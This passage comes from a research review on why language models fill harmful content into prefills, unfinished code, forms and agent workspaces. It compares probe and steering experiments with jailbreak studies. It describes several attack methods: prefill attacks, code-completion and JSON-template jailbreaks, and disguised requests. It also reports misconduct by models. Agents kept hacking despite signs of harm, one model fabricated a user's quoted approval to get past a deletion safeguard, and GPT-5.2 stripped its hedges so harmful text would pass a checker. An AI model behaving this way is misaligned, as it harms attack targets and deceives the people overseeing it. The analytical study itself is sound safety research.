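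Anthropic identified two problems. One was biased reasoning, since the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. The other was recklessness, which Anthropic defines as a tendency to keep trying to solve a task "even when this could lead to harm".

To test what would make the models stop, Anthropic restarted them from points within the original runs and changed the evidence in front of them. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 mention possible harm more often but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model had stopped by itself in the original run, but it continued the attack in most of the restarts. Claude Opus 4.7 was easier to stop, and attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

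The restarts are good evidence that agents can persist with a task despite signs of harm. They are weaker evidence that task pressure outweighs refusal, because hacking was the assigned task and the models had no reason to refuse it at the outset. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task, so it may have continued more because it had no way to stop than because it was driven to finish.

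In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did this only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the rates to real systems.

OpenAI reports a larger improvement on its own test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also reports that Astra handles harmful requests in agent settings more safely than Sol. If these results hold more widely, developers can train models to resist the pressure to finish. But a model could get better at staying within an authorised target without getting better at refusing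 to write harmful data.

### Selected tasks, ordinary use and legitimate needs

The obvious objection to Wu and colleagues is that they kept only workflows that had already got a model to produce harmful content. An automated agent wrote each workflow, tried it on five open-weight models, and revised it after unsuccessful attempts. Wu and colleagues kept a workflow only if at least one model that had refused a direct request for the harmful content produced it within five attempts.

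This selection doesn't fully explain the high failure rates, because the workflows also worked on the four commercial models in the main comparison, which were not among the five used to choose them. But the 92% average covers only three workflows, all involving data for machine-learning tools. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring harm in chemistry or biology in the same way would require experts.

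Their broader finding is that every model they tested failed in at least one configuration. That is a low bar with 53 workflows to choose from. If a model had only a 5% chance of failing on each, and the chances were independent, it would fail on at least one with probability

1 − 0.95^53 ≈ 93%

The finding shows that every tested model failed at least once, but it doesn't distinguish models that failed once from models that failed almost every time.

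#### How often this might happen in ordinary work

Wu and colleagues designed each workspace to draw out content that a model would otherwise refuse. Few users would build one by accident, so the paper's failure rates do not apply to ordinary work. Anthropic likewise considers the behaviour in its four incidents unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

Some evidence comes from everyday work, though it concerns getting around restrictions, not writing harmful text. Anthropic monitors its internal use of Claude, including test runs, and found that Fable 5.1 circumvented restrictions to reach a user's goal in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one case, the model needed a user's explicit approval before it could delete something, and it fabricated a quotation from the user giving that approval.

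That case closely resembles the program with missing names. A check required an item, the item was missing, and the model made it up. The behavior described by the task-pressure view therefore happens outside constructed tests, although apparently very rarely at Anthropic.

However, someone who wants harmful content can build the workspace on purpose. Separate safety software may still catch the result. Qwen3Guard flagged about 94% of the single-prompt answers that Wu and colleagues collected, but only after the models had begun writing them.

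#### When harmful test data is a reasonable request

People who build safety classifiers need harmful examples to test them on, and a model that writes an insulting comment for them may be doing what a sensible human colleague would do. Wu and colleagues found that training a toxic-comment classifier on model-generated examples raised its F1 score for insults on a separate hate-speech test from 0.450 to 0.829. F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is a perfect score.

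On this reading, some of the recorded failures are reasonable judgments that the usual refusal does not apply. GPT-5.2 also complied much less often when the task did not naturally require harmful data, as one would expect if it was responding to the task's purpose.

A legitimate purpose can't be the whole explanation, though. Wu and colleagues took 100 cases where GPT-5.2 had supplied harmful data and asked it directly for a dataset for the same task and software, without the files or the error message. It refused 74 times. The stated purpose was the same, so the files and error message must account for much of the difference. They may have created pressure to finish, as the task-pressure view holds, or made the purpose more believable. *SafeRedirect* (2026) assumes the first explanation, treating the failure as a drive to complete the task that a safer goal can redirect.

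The purpose also justifies some kinds of content better than others. A classifier for insults needs realistic insults, but a test of whether a filter recognises dangerous instructions rarely needs instructions that work. In the main comparison, answers that fully carried out the harmful request got the top grade, whether or not the test needed that much detail. Wu and colleagues accept that the boundary between harmful and legitimate use depends on context, but their failure rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

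## Does the model still recognise the harm?

A model that fills a gap with harmful content may not have recognised the harm, as the coverage view suggests, or it may have recognised the harm and continued, as the other two views suggest.

A model might also recognise harm without having learned to refuse in that format, so it helps to separate two internal signals. A harm signal distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, while a refusal signal distinguishes requests the model is about to refuse from those it is about to answer. Here, "recognise" means only that the model's activations or stated verdict distinguish harmful content from harmless content.

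### What a probe reads when a prefill works

Kwon looked for the harm signal in four small open-weight chat models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, then repeated the main comparison on models with 7 and 14 billion. The probe took the activations h at the last token of the request and turned them into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The weights w and the constant b came from training on harmful and harmless requests. Kwon then began each answer with a short phrase of agreement and let the model continue.

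| Model | Refusals, plain request | Refusals, after prefill | Harm score where the model complied | Harm score, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 100% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.12 |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 100% | 15% | 0.96 | – |

Refusals fell somewhat less for Qwen2.5-7B, from 98% to 24%. The answers were mostly harmful, not just missing a stock refusal phrase. In a sample of 50 answers from the smallest Qwen model, 48 were not refusals, and 45 of those contained harmful content.

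The table seems to show that the harm signal survives the prefill, but it could not have shown anything else. In these models, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it:

h_n = f(x_1, …, x_n)

The probe reads h_n at the last token of the request, before the prefill. The activations and the probe's score are therefore identical with and without the prefill. Kwon calls the intact reading "structural, not a measurement".

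The remaining finding is that the models do form a strong reading of harm, and that a weak reading does not explain why they comply. A strong reading is unsurprising in models that refuse almost every plain request. SmolLM2 is more informative because it answered 37% of the plain requests with no prefill, yet its average score over the harmful requests was 0.96. If both figures come from the same requests, the ones it answered must have averaged at least about 0.89, even if every request it refused scored 1. So SmolLM2 apparently answered many requests that it registered as harmful, even without a prefill.

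A weaker prefill gives better evidence that recognition still has some influence. With an opening that did not commit the model to helping, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and complied with 29. Kwon paired each refused request with each one the model complied with. The refused request had the higher harm score in 63% of pairs at a layer fixed in advance and 72% at the best layer, compared with 50% expected by chance. The length of the request and the number of alarming words were almost no help in predicting refusal. If the harm signal affects the outcome after a weak opening but not after a strong one, "outweighed" is a reasonable description. But 70 requests is a small sample, and choosing the best layer after seeing the results inflates the 72% figure.

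The probe's high scores may also partly reflect the style of the well-known test set it was trained on. It gave an average score of 0.97 to harmful requests from that set, but only 0.49 to unsafe requests worded differently. After training on a second collection as well, it flagged 64% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 12%. This sensitivity to wording matters for half-finished documents because they read even less like plain requests.

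### Putting the harm signal back

Since the prefill can't change the reading of the request, whatever it does must happen in the answer. Kwon tested this by adding the harm signal to the model's activations there:

h_t ← h_t + α d

Here d is the direction that the probe associates with harm, t is a position in the answer, and α sets the strength. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding the signal throughout the answer brought refusals back to 41%. Adding it only to the first half worked just as well, at 42%. Adding it to the second half restored only 6%, even at twice the strength.

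"Half" refers to a very short stretch of text, since the whole window was 22 tokens and the first few were the prefill. When Kwon added the signal only to tokens the model had generated after the prefill, refusals came back in at most 3% of cases. The experiment therefore shows that changing how the model represents the prefill can restore refusal, but not that the model would stop if it noticed the harm a paragraph later.

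Disturbing a model's activations in almost any way might stop it from completing a harmful answer, so the experiments need controls. In the most drastic version, Kwon replaced the activations at the start of the answer with the average for harmful requests, and refusals returned to 100%. Replacing them with the average for harmless requests also gave 100%, so the effect had nothing to do with harm. The gentler version, which added the harm direction to the activations, held up better. It restored refusals in 48% of cases in one run, compared with an average of 14% for 24 random directions of the same size. On requests not used to find the direction, the figures were 42% and 13%. Individual random directions ranged from 0% to 60%, but the harm direction did clearly better than their average.

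A different intervention had a stronger effect. Kwon measured the average difference between the model's activations when it was refusing and when it was complying after a prefill, then added that difference early in the answer. Refusals rose to 74% on new requests, compared with 0% for a random change of the same size, and responses to harmless requests hardly changed. The added difference captures the whole state of refusing, including but not limited to the model's assessment of harm. The two interventions differ in more than content, so their success rates aren't strictly comparable, but the result is weak evidence that the prefilled model lacks the start of a refusal more than it lacks information about harm.

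#### The same hold in a model with no refusal training

A prefill might switch off a safety mechanism, or just be text that the model continues. To find out which, Kwon cut the attention links from the first few generated tokens to the prefill. As a control, Kwon cut links carrying the same total attention to other parts of the text.

| Model | What was measured | Prefill, links intact | Links to prefill cut | Same amount cut elsewhere |
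|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B chat | refusals | 3% | 24% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B chat | harmful content | 51% | 18% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | harmful content | 64% | 25% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | harmful content | 68% | 30% | 66% |

The base models have no refusal training to switch off, yet cutting the links reduced their harmful content about as much as it did in the models with refusal training. Cutting the same links later in the answer had almost no effect in either kind of model. This is good evidence for the continuation view's central claim that ordinary text prediction leads models to continue text that has already been started.

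Safety training did affect where probability went when the links were cut. In the chat model, about 24% of the probability taken from the harmful continuation went to words that open a refusal, compared with 3% in the base model. Kwon calls this a small pull towards refusal on top of a mostly general mechanism. Even this effect may vary by model, since cutting the links in the 7-billion-parameter chat model removed the harmful content but didn't increase refusals.

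### Harmful material inside harmless tasks

With a prefill, the harmful request is explicit, but in many documents the user asks for something ordinary and the harm is in the material. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied this situation, using text that was already complete, in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*. They had an uncensored model write harmful passages in ten categories, kept the 1,357 that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, and combined each with nine everyday tasks, such as translating, summarising or extending the passage. They gave every combination to nine models and used the same tool to check the answers for harm.

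Averaged over the tasks, 36% of GPT-5.2's answers and 39% of Gemini 3 Pro's were harmful, compared with 22% for the much older GPT-4 Turbo and 4% for Llama 3 8B. Translation had the highest rate, at 51% across the models, and tasks where the model had to write mostly from its own knowledge had the lowest.

Chu and colleagues tested whether six older models could tell that material was harmful by telling them to check 94 hateful passages for safety before translating them. People judged the answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 100% to 28%, and the rates for the other five models, including GPT-4 Turbo, fell below 5%. Each model's action matched its own verdict at least 93.5% of the time, so a model that called a passage harmful nearly always declined to translate it.

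Chu and colleagues conclude that the models had been "unwitting accomplices" that could recognise the harm but did not check for it. On this account, a model doesn't check until someone asks. This differs from the explanations that an unfamiliar format prevents the model from recognising the harm, or that the model recognises it but other considerations outweigh it.

The experiment can't quite establish this. An instruction to check for safety also implies that declining is acceptable. The models may have recognised the harm all along, as the ones Kwon studied did, and the instruction may have changed only how they interpreted the user's request. A cleaner comparison would tell some models that they may decline, without asking them to check, and ask others to judge whether the text is safe but translate it either way. GPT-4 Turbo's results give some reason for doubt. It produced harmful translations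 23 percentage points more often when told not to check than when given no instruction, so it was presumably already doing some checking by default.

Whether translating a hateful passage is a failure is also debatable. Chu and colleagues compare the models with professional translators, who should refuse some material under their code of ethics. But moderators, historians and courts need hateful texts translated, and the models had no information about who was asking.

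Because these passages were ordinary prose, an unfamiliar format can't explain why models processed them. An unfamiliar task might, which would fit the coverage view. Chu and colleagues read 500 examples from a large public dataset of human preferences, the kind developers use to train models to be helpful and harmless, and found none that resembled a translation task. Few studies have directly examined what safety examples leave out, but this dataset dates from 2022 and current developers use others.

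Mixing harmful text with harmless text also had an effect. In material of about 1,000 tokens, four of the six models produced harmful translations 29 to 49 percentage points more often when only a tenth of the text was harmful than when all of it was. Much of a half-finished form or code file is harmless, so a model could miss the harm there because of the surrounding text rather than the table or code format.

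### Agents that name the harm and carry on

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows whether it recognised the harm. Wu and colleagues publish excerpts from MiMo-7B-RL, a small open-weight reasoning model, as it worked on a task that required both an acceptable and an unacceptable answer to a request promoting body shaming. The model planned a refusal for the acceptable answer and noted that it should explain why the request was harmful. It then planned the harmful answer and concluded that the two together would make the checks pass. It never considers declining the task in the excerpts.

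The task had already labelled the second answer as unsafe, so the model could have called it harmful by copying the label. The result is therefore consistent with the task-pressure view but doesn't confirm it. A better test would use labels that don't indicate which answer is unsafe.

The evidence from GPT-5.2's run as an agent is harder to dismiss. The checker rejected its heavily qualified first answer, and the model reasoned that because of its hedges the text "didn't read as policy-violating". It removed the hedges, and the new version passed. The rejection had indicated only that the text was not harmful enough, not what would make it more harmful. So GPT-5.2 evidently knew what separates a harmful answer from a cautious one, and used that knowledge to meet the requirement.

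The excerpts fit two readings. The model may have recognised the harm but given more weight to finishing the task, or it may have seen the examples as legitimate test data, in which case there was no conflict between finishing and refusing. Wu and colleagues also selected the excerpts as illustrations, and written reasoning may leave out some of what influenced an answer.

The safety reminder that Wu and colleagues tried substantially helped only Claude Sonnet 4.5, and only in the single-prompt setting. If these models had complied only because they didn't notice the harm, the reminder should have worked as well as the one for translation. The failures therefore seem to have some cause besides a missing check, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different models and content.

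### Plain requests and disguised ones

So far, models' recognition of harm seems fairly robust. The main evidence against this comes from requests rewritten as code, but the refusal direction that Liang and colleagues used couldn't show whether a model had missed the harm in such requests or had noticed it but not refused.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harm and refusal signals separately in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They took the harm signal from the last token of the user's request and the refusal signal from the markers that follow it. They then built a second pair of signals from the first 32 tokens of the answer to see whether recognition returned once the model was writing. The table describes successful attacks on Llama, and Qwen showed similar patterns.

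| How the request was disguised | Harm signal at the request | Refusal signal at the request | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not disguised | strong | strong | strong |
| Asking the model to play a character | strong | suppressed | strong |
| Rewording it to sound acceptable | suppressed | active | strong |
| Rewriting it as code | suppressed | suppressed | weak |

When a request was only reworded, the model first treated it as harmless, then recognised the harm while writing the answer. Chua and colleagues argue that this is too late for the model to change its response. Anthropic's trace of Claude 3.5 Haiku shows a milder case of the same delay, in which the model refused only after writing a sentence of instructions.

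The harm signal is weakest for code, in both the request and the answer. The paper is inconsistent about how weak it is. One passage reports that code answers form a separate group with moderate readings, clearly apart from harmless answers, while another reports that the models treat them as fully benign.

A training experiment in the same paper also suggests that the models still recognise some of the harm. Chua and colleagues trained the models so that the harm signal and the refusal signal would rise together, which can only help if there is some harm signal. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of reworded requests from an automated attack fell from 47% to 6%, but the rate for requests rewritten as code fell only from 35% to 29%. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the rate for code fell from 69% to 24%, so a larger model may recognise more of the harm in code.

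The results for plain and disguised requests can therefore both be right. A prefill leaves the request unchanged, so the model reads it as it would any other harmful request, whereas a disguise changes the text the model reads. Kwon likewise distinguishes attacks that act on the answer from attacks that alter the prompt. A half-finished document can resemble either kind of request, depending on how openly it states what is missing. A table with an explicit heading and one empty cell should be close to a plain request. If the harmful requirement in a code file follows only from how several parts fit together, the model may have little to recognise until it starts filling the gap.

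This division favours the coverage view for disguised code and the other two views for plain requests, but the evidence on disguised code has a weakness. Chua and colleagues derived their signals from ordinary harmful requests and the answers to them. If the model represents harm differently in code, a direction learned from prose might miss it, so the signals could fail to carry over even if the model recognises the harm. Chua and colleagues suggest including disguised requests when deriving the signals, but leave that to later work.

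Tool calls raise a similar problem. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) compared descriptions of the same tools written as a formal schema and as plain text. With the schema, harmful and harmless requests lay much closer together along the refusal direction at the first token of the answer. A structured format therefore seems to weaken the start of a refusal even when the request is not disguised. Because the direction came from refusals in ordinary chat, the finding could mean either that the model misses the harm or that it recognises the harm but has not learned to refuse in that format.

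### What a decisive test would measure

A better test would put the same harmful content into prose, a table and a code file, with the missing part stated openly in one version and only implied in another. It would measure the harm and refusal signals at the request, just before the gap, and at every token the model writes into it. Measuring them that often takes little time. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), probes ran in under a millisecond, while generation typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds.

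The probe would have to be trained on harmful and harmless examples in each format, and shown to work on new examples in that format. The words at the point of measurement would also have to be the same in every condition, because Kwon's harm reading largely depended on them. At the first token of the answer, the reading was 2.80 without a prefill and 0.22 with one. This drop doesn't show that the model stopped recognising the harm, since starting the answer with an irrelevant, harmless phrase lowered the reading even further, to −0.82.

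Because probes can mislead, the test should also get a verdict from the model itself. *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025) does this by showing a model its own partial answer and comparing the probabilities it gives to the words "harmful" and "harmless". *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) is less direct. It adds a disclaimer to the unfinished answer and measures how surprising the model finds it:

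L = −(1/m) × Σ log P(d_i | x, y, d_<i)

Here x is the request, y the answer so far, and d_1 to d_m the tokens of a disclaimer calling the content illegal and unethical. A low L means that the model gives the disclaimer a high probability of coming next. Both methods need harmless text on the same subjects for comparison, since a disclaimer might also be likely after a news report about a crime.

With the harm signal, the refusal signal and the model's verdict in hand, the explanations come apart:

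| Harm signal at the gap | Refusal signal at the gap | Model's verdict on its text | What this would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| weak | weak | harmless | the model doesn't recognise the harm in this form |
| weak | weak | harmful | it can recognise the harm but doesn't do so while working |
| strong | weak | harmful | it recognises the harm, but this doesn't set off a refusal |
| strong | strong | harmful | begun text or task pressure outweighs a refusal that has started |

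The third result would still have two possible explanations. Refusal training might never have connected harm with refusal in that format, which is the coverage view, or the connection might exist but be suppressed by the half-finished text. Putting the complete request into the same format would help tell these apart, because a refusal would show that the connection exists.

Correlations alone would not establish the cause, so researchers would also need to strengthen the harm signal at the gap and see whether refusal returns, with random directions as a control. If strengthening the signal restored refusal in code but random changes did not, weak recognition would be a likely cause. Researchers should also run the same intervention on a plain request after a prefill, where recognition of the request is not in doubt.

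There is still little evidence from measurements taken while the model is writing its answer. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) reported probe results for the first tokens after a prefill, but a note added in November 2026 withdraws support for them because of errors in the evaluation code. The remaining experiments that measure or change these internal signals used open-weight models with at most 72 billion parameters, and most of the models were much smaller. Only the developers of the leading commercial models can run such experiments on them.

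## Does being unfinished matter in itself?

Researchers can also test the three explanations without looking inside a model, by changing one feature of a request and keeping the rest fixed. Few studies of half-finished documents do this. Turning a harmful question into a code file with a gap changes the format, hides part of the meaning, suggests a professional purpose and leaves the text incomplete. If the model then complies, any of these could be the reason. Kim and colleagues isolated the gap by comparing complete and incomplete versions of the same questions in prose. With turn markers in place, the gap had a large effect on one small model and no clear effect on another.

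### Forms with no honest answer

The cleanest comparison uses harmless content. *PhantomFill* tested thirteen models on questions they could not answer from the supplied material. In the main set, each model saw a social media post with its number of likes and replies, but not the replies. The model then had to describe how people had reacted, so any specific description was invented.

Models answered the same question about the same post in free text, in a JSON form where every field could be left empty or marked "insufficient evidence", or in a JSON form where every field was required. The table shows how often some of the models invented a reaction, with most rates measured on 40 posts.

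| Model | Free text | Form with a way out | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

In free text, GPT-5.5 admitted 98% of the time that it had no replies to base an answer on. When the form had required fields, it invented an answer all 40 times, but it never did when the form included an "insufficient evidence" option. Both forms had the same blanks in the same JSON format, so neither the blanks nor the format was enough to make GPT-5.5 invent something. The difference was whether the form allowed an honest answer. GPT-5.5 could also have ignored the form, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did all 40 times, explaining in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields.

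The paper concludes that the form itself causes models to make things up, but the evidence for this comes largely from GPT-5.5. Seven of the nine open-weight models already invented reactions at least 88% of the time in free text, so a form could not raise their rates much. Haiku showed the opposite effect, inventing reactions in more than half of its free-text answers but in none of the required forms.

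The opt-out made little difference to most open-weight models, which still invented reactions 60% to 100% of the time. To rule out that they were unable to produce it, the study ran five of them with grammar-constrained decoding that allowed it. In about 200 answers, they never used the opt-out for the three fields describing the reaction, but used it 12 times for a fourth field, on how controversial the post was. The paper interprets this as the models choosing to answer rather than opt out. A simpler explanation is that these models usually invented a reaction in free text too, so there was no honest answer for the form to replace.

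A second set of questions used 20 customer support tickets for calls with no transcript. GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood every time, because it had to pick one from a fixed list. It never invented a quotation, because that field accepted any text, so it could write that none was available. The three Claude models invented nothing, although Sonnet had nearly always invented the reactions to posts. When the tickets included a transcript, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly, so general caution does not explain Claude's refusals.

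These results favour the task-pressure view, at least for GPT-5.5, because the same gap caused no problem until the form required an entry. But describing an imaginary crowd breaks no safety rule, so refusal training may not have been involved. A model might be less likely to fill in a required field if the missing content were dangerous.

### Harmful questions with set answers

*When Choices Become Risks* comes closer to testing this, because it put the same harmful questions to 14 models in open and multiple-choice form. It used 300 questions written by people, in Chinese and English. About 5% of answers to the open questions contained concrete harmful detail, compared with 53% in Chinese and 52% in English when the model had to choose among harmful options and explain its choice. Answers that gave only a letter didn't count.

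However, the options contained harmful material, so the multiple-choice version differed in content as well as format. Removing the options while still asking for an answer and an explanation reduced the success rate on GPT-4o in Chinese from 31% to 9%, measured by a looser standard of harm.

In another control, the researchers kept the harmful questions but made the options harmless. Across four models, the rate of concrete harmful answers fell from 27–71% to at most 2%, although the models still usually chose an option. The paper takes this as evidence that the pressure to complete a multiple-choice task doesn't explain the harm by itself, but that doesn't quite follow, because a harmless option also lets the model finish the task safely. As with the forms, a way out helped the stronger model far more than the weaker one. Adding an option to refuse had a similar effect on GPT-4o, lowering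 its rate in English from 34% to 1%, but Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell only from 70% to 65%.

Many models complied less often when they were also asked for a concrete procedure and, if possible, a better method. The rate of concrete harmful answers fell from 53% to 32% in Chinese and from 52% to 44% in English. This drop is harder to explain on the task-pressure view, since the task now involved more. The coverage view explains it better, because an explicit demand for instructions resembles the requests that models learned to refuse.

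### The same content as prose and as data

Failure First, a project that publishes its own reports, gave four mid-sized open-weight models five tasks and tried to keep the harmful content comparable across them. Direct requests to write the content succeeded 22.5% of the time. Requests to fill in a JSON template with it succeeded in all 40 attempts.

The JSON template apparently already contained the harmful values, whereas a direct request left the model to write them, so the comparison is partly between copying harmful material and writing it. Translation and summarising each succeeded 95% of the time without a gap in a document to fill, so the high rate for JSON is poor evidence that a gap matters. One model, Gemma 3 27B, also graded all the answers, including its own.

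Failure First's *The Format-Lock Paradox* reports that requests for structured output succeeded more often than ordinary harmful requests on stronger models: 30% against 4% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 47% against 9% on GPT-5.2, and 24% against 2% on Gemini 3 Flash. But the two sets of requests were different, and each model answered only 19 to 23 of the structured ones. The judge also wrongly flagged 31% of harmless baseline answers, which is higher than Claude's or Gemini's success rate on structured requests. Its error rate must have been lower on the ordinary requests, where success rates were below 10%, but it may have been that high on the structured ones. Failure First proposes a follow-up test with identical content.

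There is better evidence from harmless content that some formats change what models write. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, asked models for one-word answers to requests such as naming a tree. The study measured how unusual each answer a was by its surprisal:

s(a) = −log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is roughly the share of the other models' answers that were the same word. A common answer has low surprisal. Asking for the word in JSON lowered the average from 1.80 to 1.58 bits, so models converged on the most common answers. XML, another format that models often have to write, had a similar effect. The data formats YAML and CSV had no reliable effect, and asking for the word in square brackets made answers slightly more varied. Using software to enforce the JSON format had almost no effect beyond that of asking for it.

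All of these formats gave the model one slot to fill, so the slot can't explain why JSON and XML differed from the rest. Parikh suspects that training models to use tools is a large part of the reason. The effect is small and has nothing to do with harm, but because of it, researchers who compare an unfinished JSON file with a finished paragraph can't attribute the whole difference to the empty slot.

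### Unfinished code with nothing added

The high success rate of Liang and colleagues' code-completion prompts came from code plus a fixed set of instructions. They varied those instructions on one model, GPT-4o:

| What accompanied the unfinished code | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full instructions | 90% |
| Full instructions, reworded | 72% |
| A minimal request to complete the code | 40% |
| Nothing | 36% |
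| Full instructions without the ban on refusing | 32% |

The bare code succeeded 36% of the time, so most of the 90% success rate depended on the instructions. Removing the ban on refusing was enough to erase their advantage. The instructions therefore seem to have worked mainly by discouraging refusal, and only slightly by telling the model to complete something.

The 36% success rate still needs explaining, because nobody had asked GPT-4o to do anything. It may have continued the code because the code was incomplete, as the continuation view holds, or because it didn't recognize the harm when it was written as code. PAIR, the older prose-rewriting method, succeeded 32% of the time on the same model, so unfinished code alone was about as effective as a well-worded request. To measure the effect of leaving the code unfinished, Liang and colleagues would have needed to test the same code with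 nothing missing, followed by a question about it.

### What a plausible purpose adds

In the workflows that Wu and colleagues built, the harmful data had an apparent use, such as testing a safety classifier. To see how much this mattered, they compared three single-prompt tasks that each left the model to supply harmful content. One was a genuine classifier test, another was a fabricated task with no real tool behind it, and the third involved a tool that answered questions about a text, which doesn't require harmful data.

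| Model | Genuine task | Fabricated task | Unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% | 94% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 43% | 23% |

Every task had a gap, yet GPT-5.2's failure rate was 74 percentage points lower on the unrelated task than on the genuine one. The continuation view doesn't predict such a large difference, unless an implausible task also makes the harmful text a less likely continuation. The task's purpose affected DeepSeek-V3.2 much less. The two models were given different fabricated tasks, one using a nonexistent software library and the other asking for a table, so the 43% and 94% failure rates are not directly comparable.

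Purpose was not enough either. As described earlier, GPT-5.2 refused 74 of 100 direct requests for the same kind of data for the same genuine task. Together, the results suggest that the two factors reinforce each other:

| GPT-5.2 | Task that needs the data | Unrelated task |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished files and an error message | 97% harmful | 23% harmful |
| Direct request | 26% not refused | not tested |

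Neither a plausible purpose nor an unfinished workspace produced a high rate on its own, though one of them should have if each had a separate effect. The comparison is rough, because an answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless, and the 100 direct requests came from cases where the workspace had already succeeded. The files also differed from the direct request in format and length, as well as in having a gap.

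#### A crossed experiment on continuing bad advice

In a more careful experiment, Liu, Wang and colleagues (*Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, 2026) found a similar interaction for a different kind of failure, emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour on one subject spreads to unrelated ones. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of advice about money or extreme sports, then asked it ordinary questions on other subjects. They varied whether the advice was reckless or sensible, and whether the prompt invited the model to continue in the same manner.

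| Advice shown | Neutral prompt | Invitation to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 0–1% | 54% |
| Sensible | 0% | 0% |

Reckless advice had almost no effect unless the prompt presented it as something to continue. Formatting the same text as questions and answers also had no effect if the prompt labelled them as bad examples or as somebody else's. But when the advice appeared as a series of sample replies with the next one left open, the share of answers that a judge model found seriously misaligned was 30 to 32 percentage points higher than when the advice appeared as documents to consult.

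The open reply slot resembles a half-finished document, and the harmful text was the same in both versions, so this is good evidence that an invitation to continue can matter apart from the content. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following would produce the same results, since a model told to imitate reckless advice will give reckless advice. They also didn't ask the model to supply anything it would normally refuse.

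The effect varied widely between models. Grok 4.1 followed the reckless pattern when the pattern appeared as Grok's own earlier replies but almost never when it appeared as tool output, while Gemini followed it in both cases. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect. A tendency to continue text that is already started may therefore be strong in some current models and absent in others, even though all of them were first trained to predict text.

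### Does the pull grow with capability?

Weak models often fail to complete a harmful document because they can't do the task. Wu and colleagues showed this by putting completed examples of the classifier test before the unfinished one. Qwen 2.5-14B supplied harmful content 22% of the time without an example and 96% of the time with one. The smaller Qwen 2.5-3B went from 6% to 82%, while GPT-5.2 stayed at 90%.

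It helps to separate the two things that have to happen:

P(harmful completion) = P(able to do the task) × P(does not decline, given that it is able)

If the example made Qwen 2.5-14B fully able to do the task and changed nothing else, the model would have declined only 4% of the time. Its ability without the example would have been 0.22 / 0.96, or about 23%. The original 22% would therefore have reflected confusion rather than caution.

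But the example probably did change something else, because it contained harmful content that had passed the checks. The model saw a finished harmful entry followed by an empty one, and the continuation view would also predict a rise in harmful completions in that case. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't separate understanding the task from the influence of the example's content. An example with harmless content would help separate the two.

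Other evidence also suggests that greater capability makes the problem worse. Among Qwen models with about 14 billion parameters, harmful completions without an example rose from 11% in version 1.5 to 22% in version 2.5 and 80% in version 3. Wu and colleagues have recorded cases in much newer models, including Claude Fable 5, though individual cases don't give a failure rate. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) found that smaller models refused harmful requests written as verse more often than larger models from the same developer, possibly because the smaller models didn't understand the requests.

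The multiple-choice results suggest the opposite. On the questions written by people, the highest success rate in any format was below 6% for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 but above 90% for Mistral 7B and Qwen3-4B. However, on Chinese questions that GPT-5 had written, the highest rates rose to 83% for GPT-5 and almost 100% for Claude. Those questions may have been closer to the boundary of what models should refuse, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the models became more willing to help with something clearly dangerous.

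Stronger models also follow formats more easily. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that answering in JSON lowered accuracy by 28 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini but 12 for GPT-4o. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found substantial losses in open-weight models and little or none in most recent commercial ones. If following a format leaves a model less able to judge whether a request is harmful, stronger models should be less affected. Neither paper tested this, and a strong model's skill at filling in forms could equally make it more useful to an attacker.

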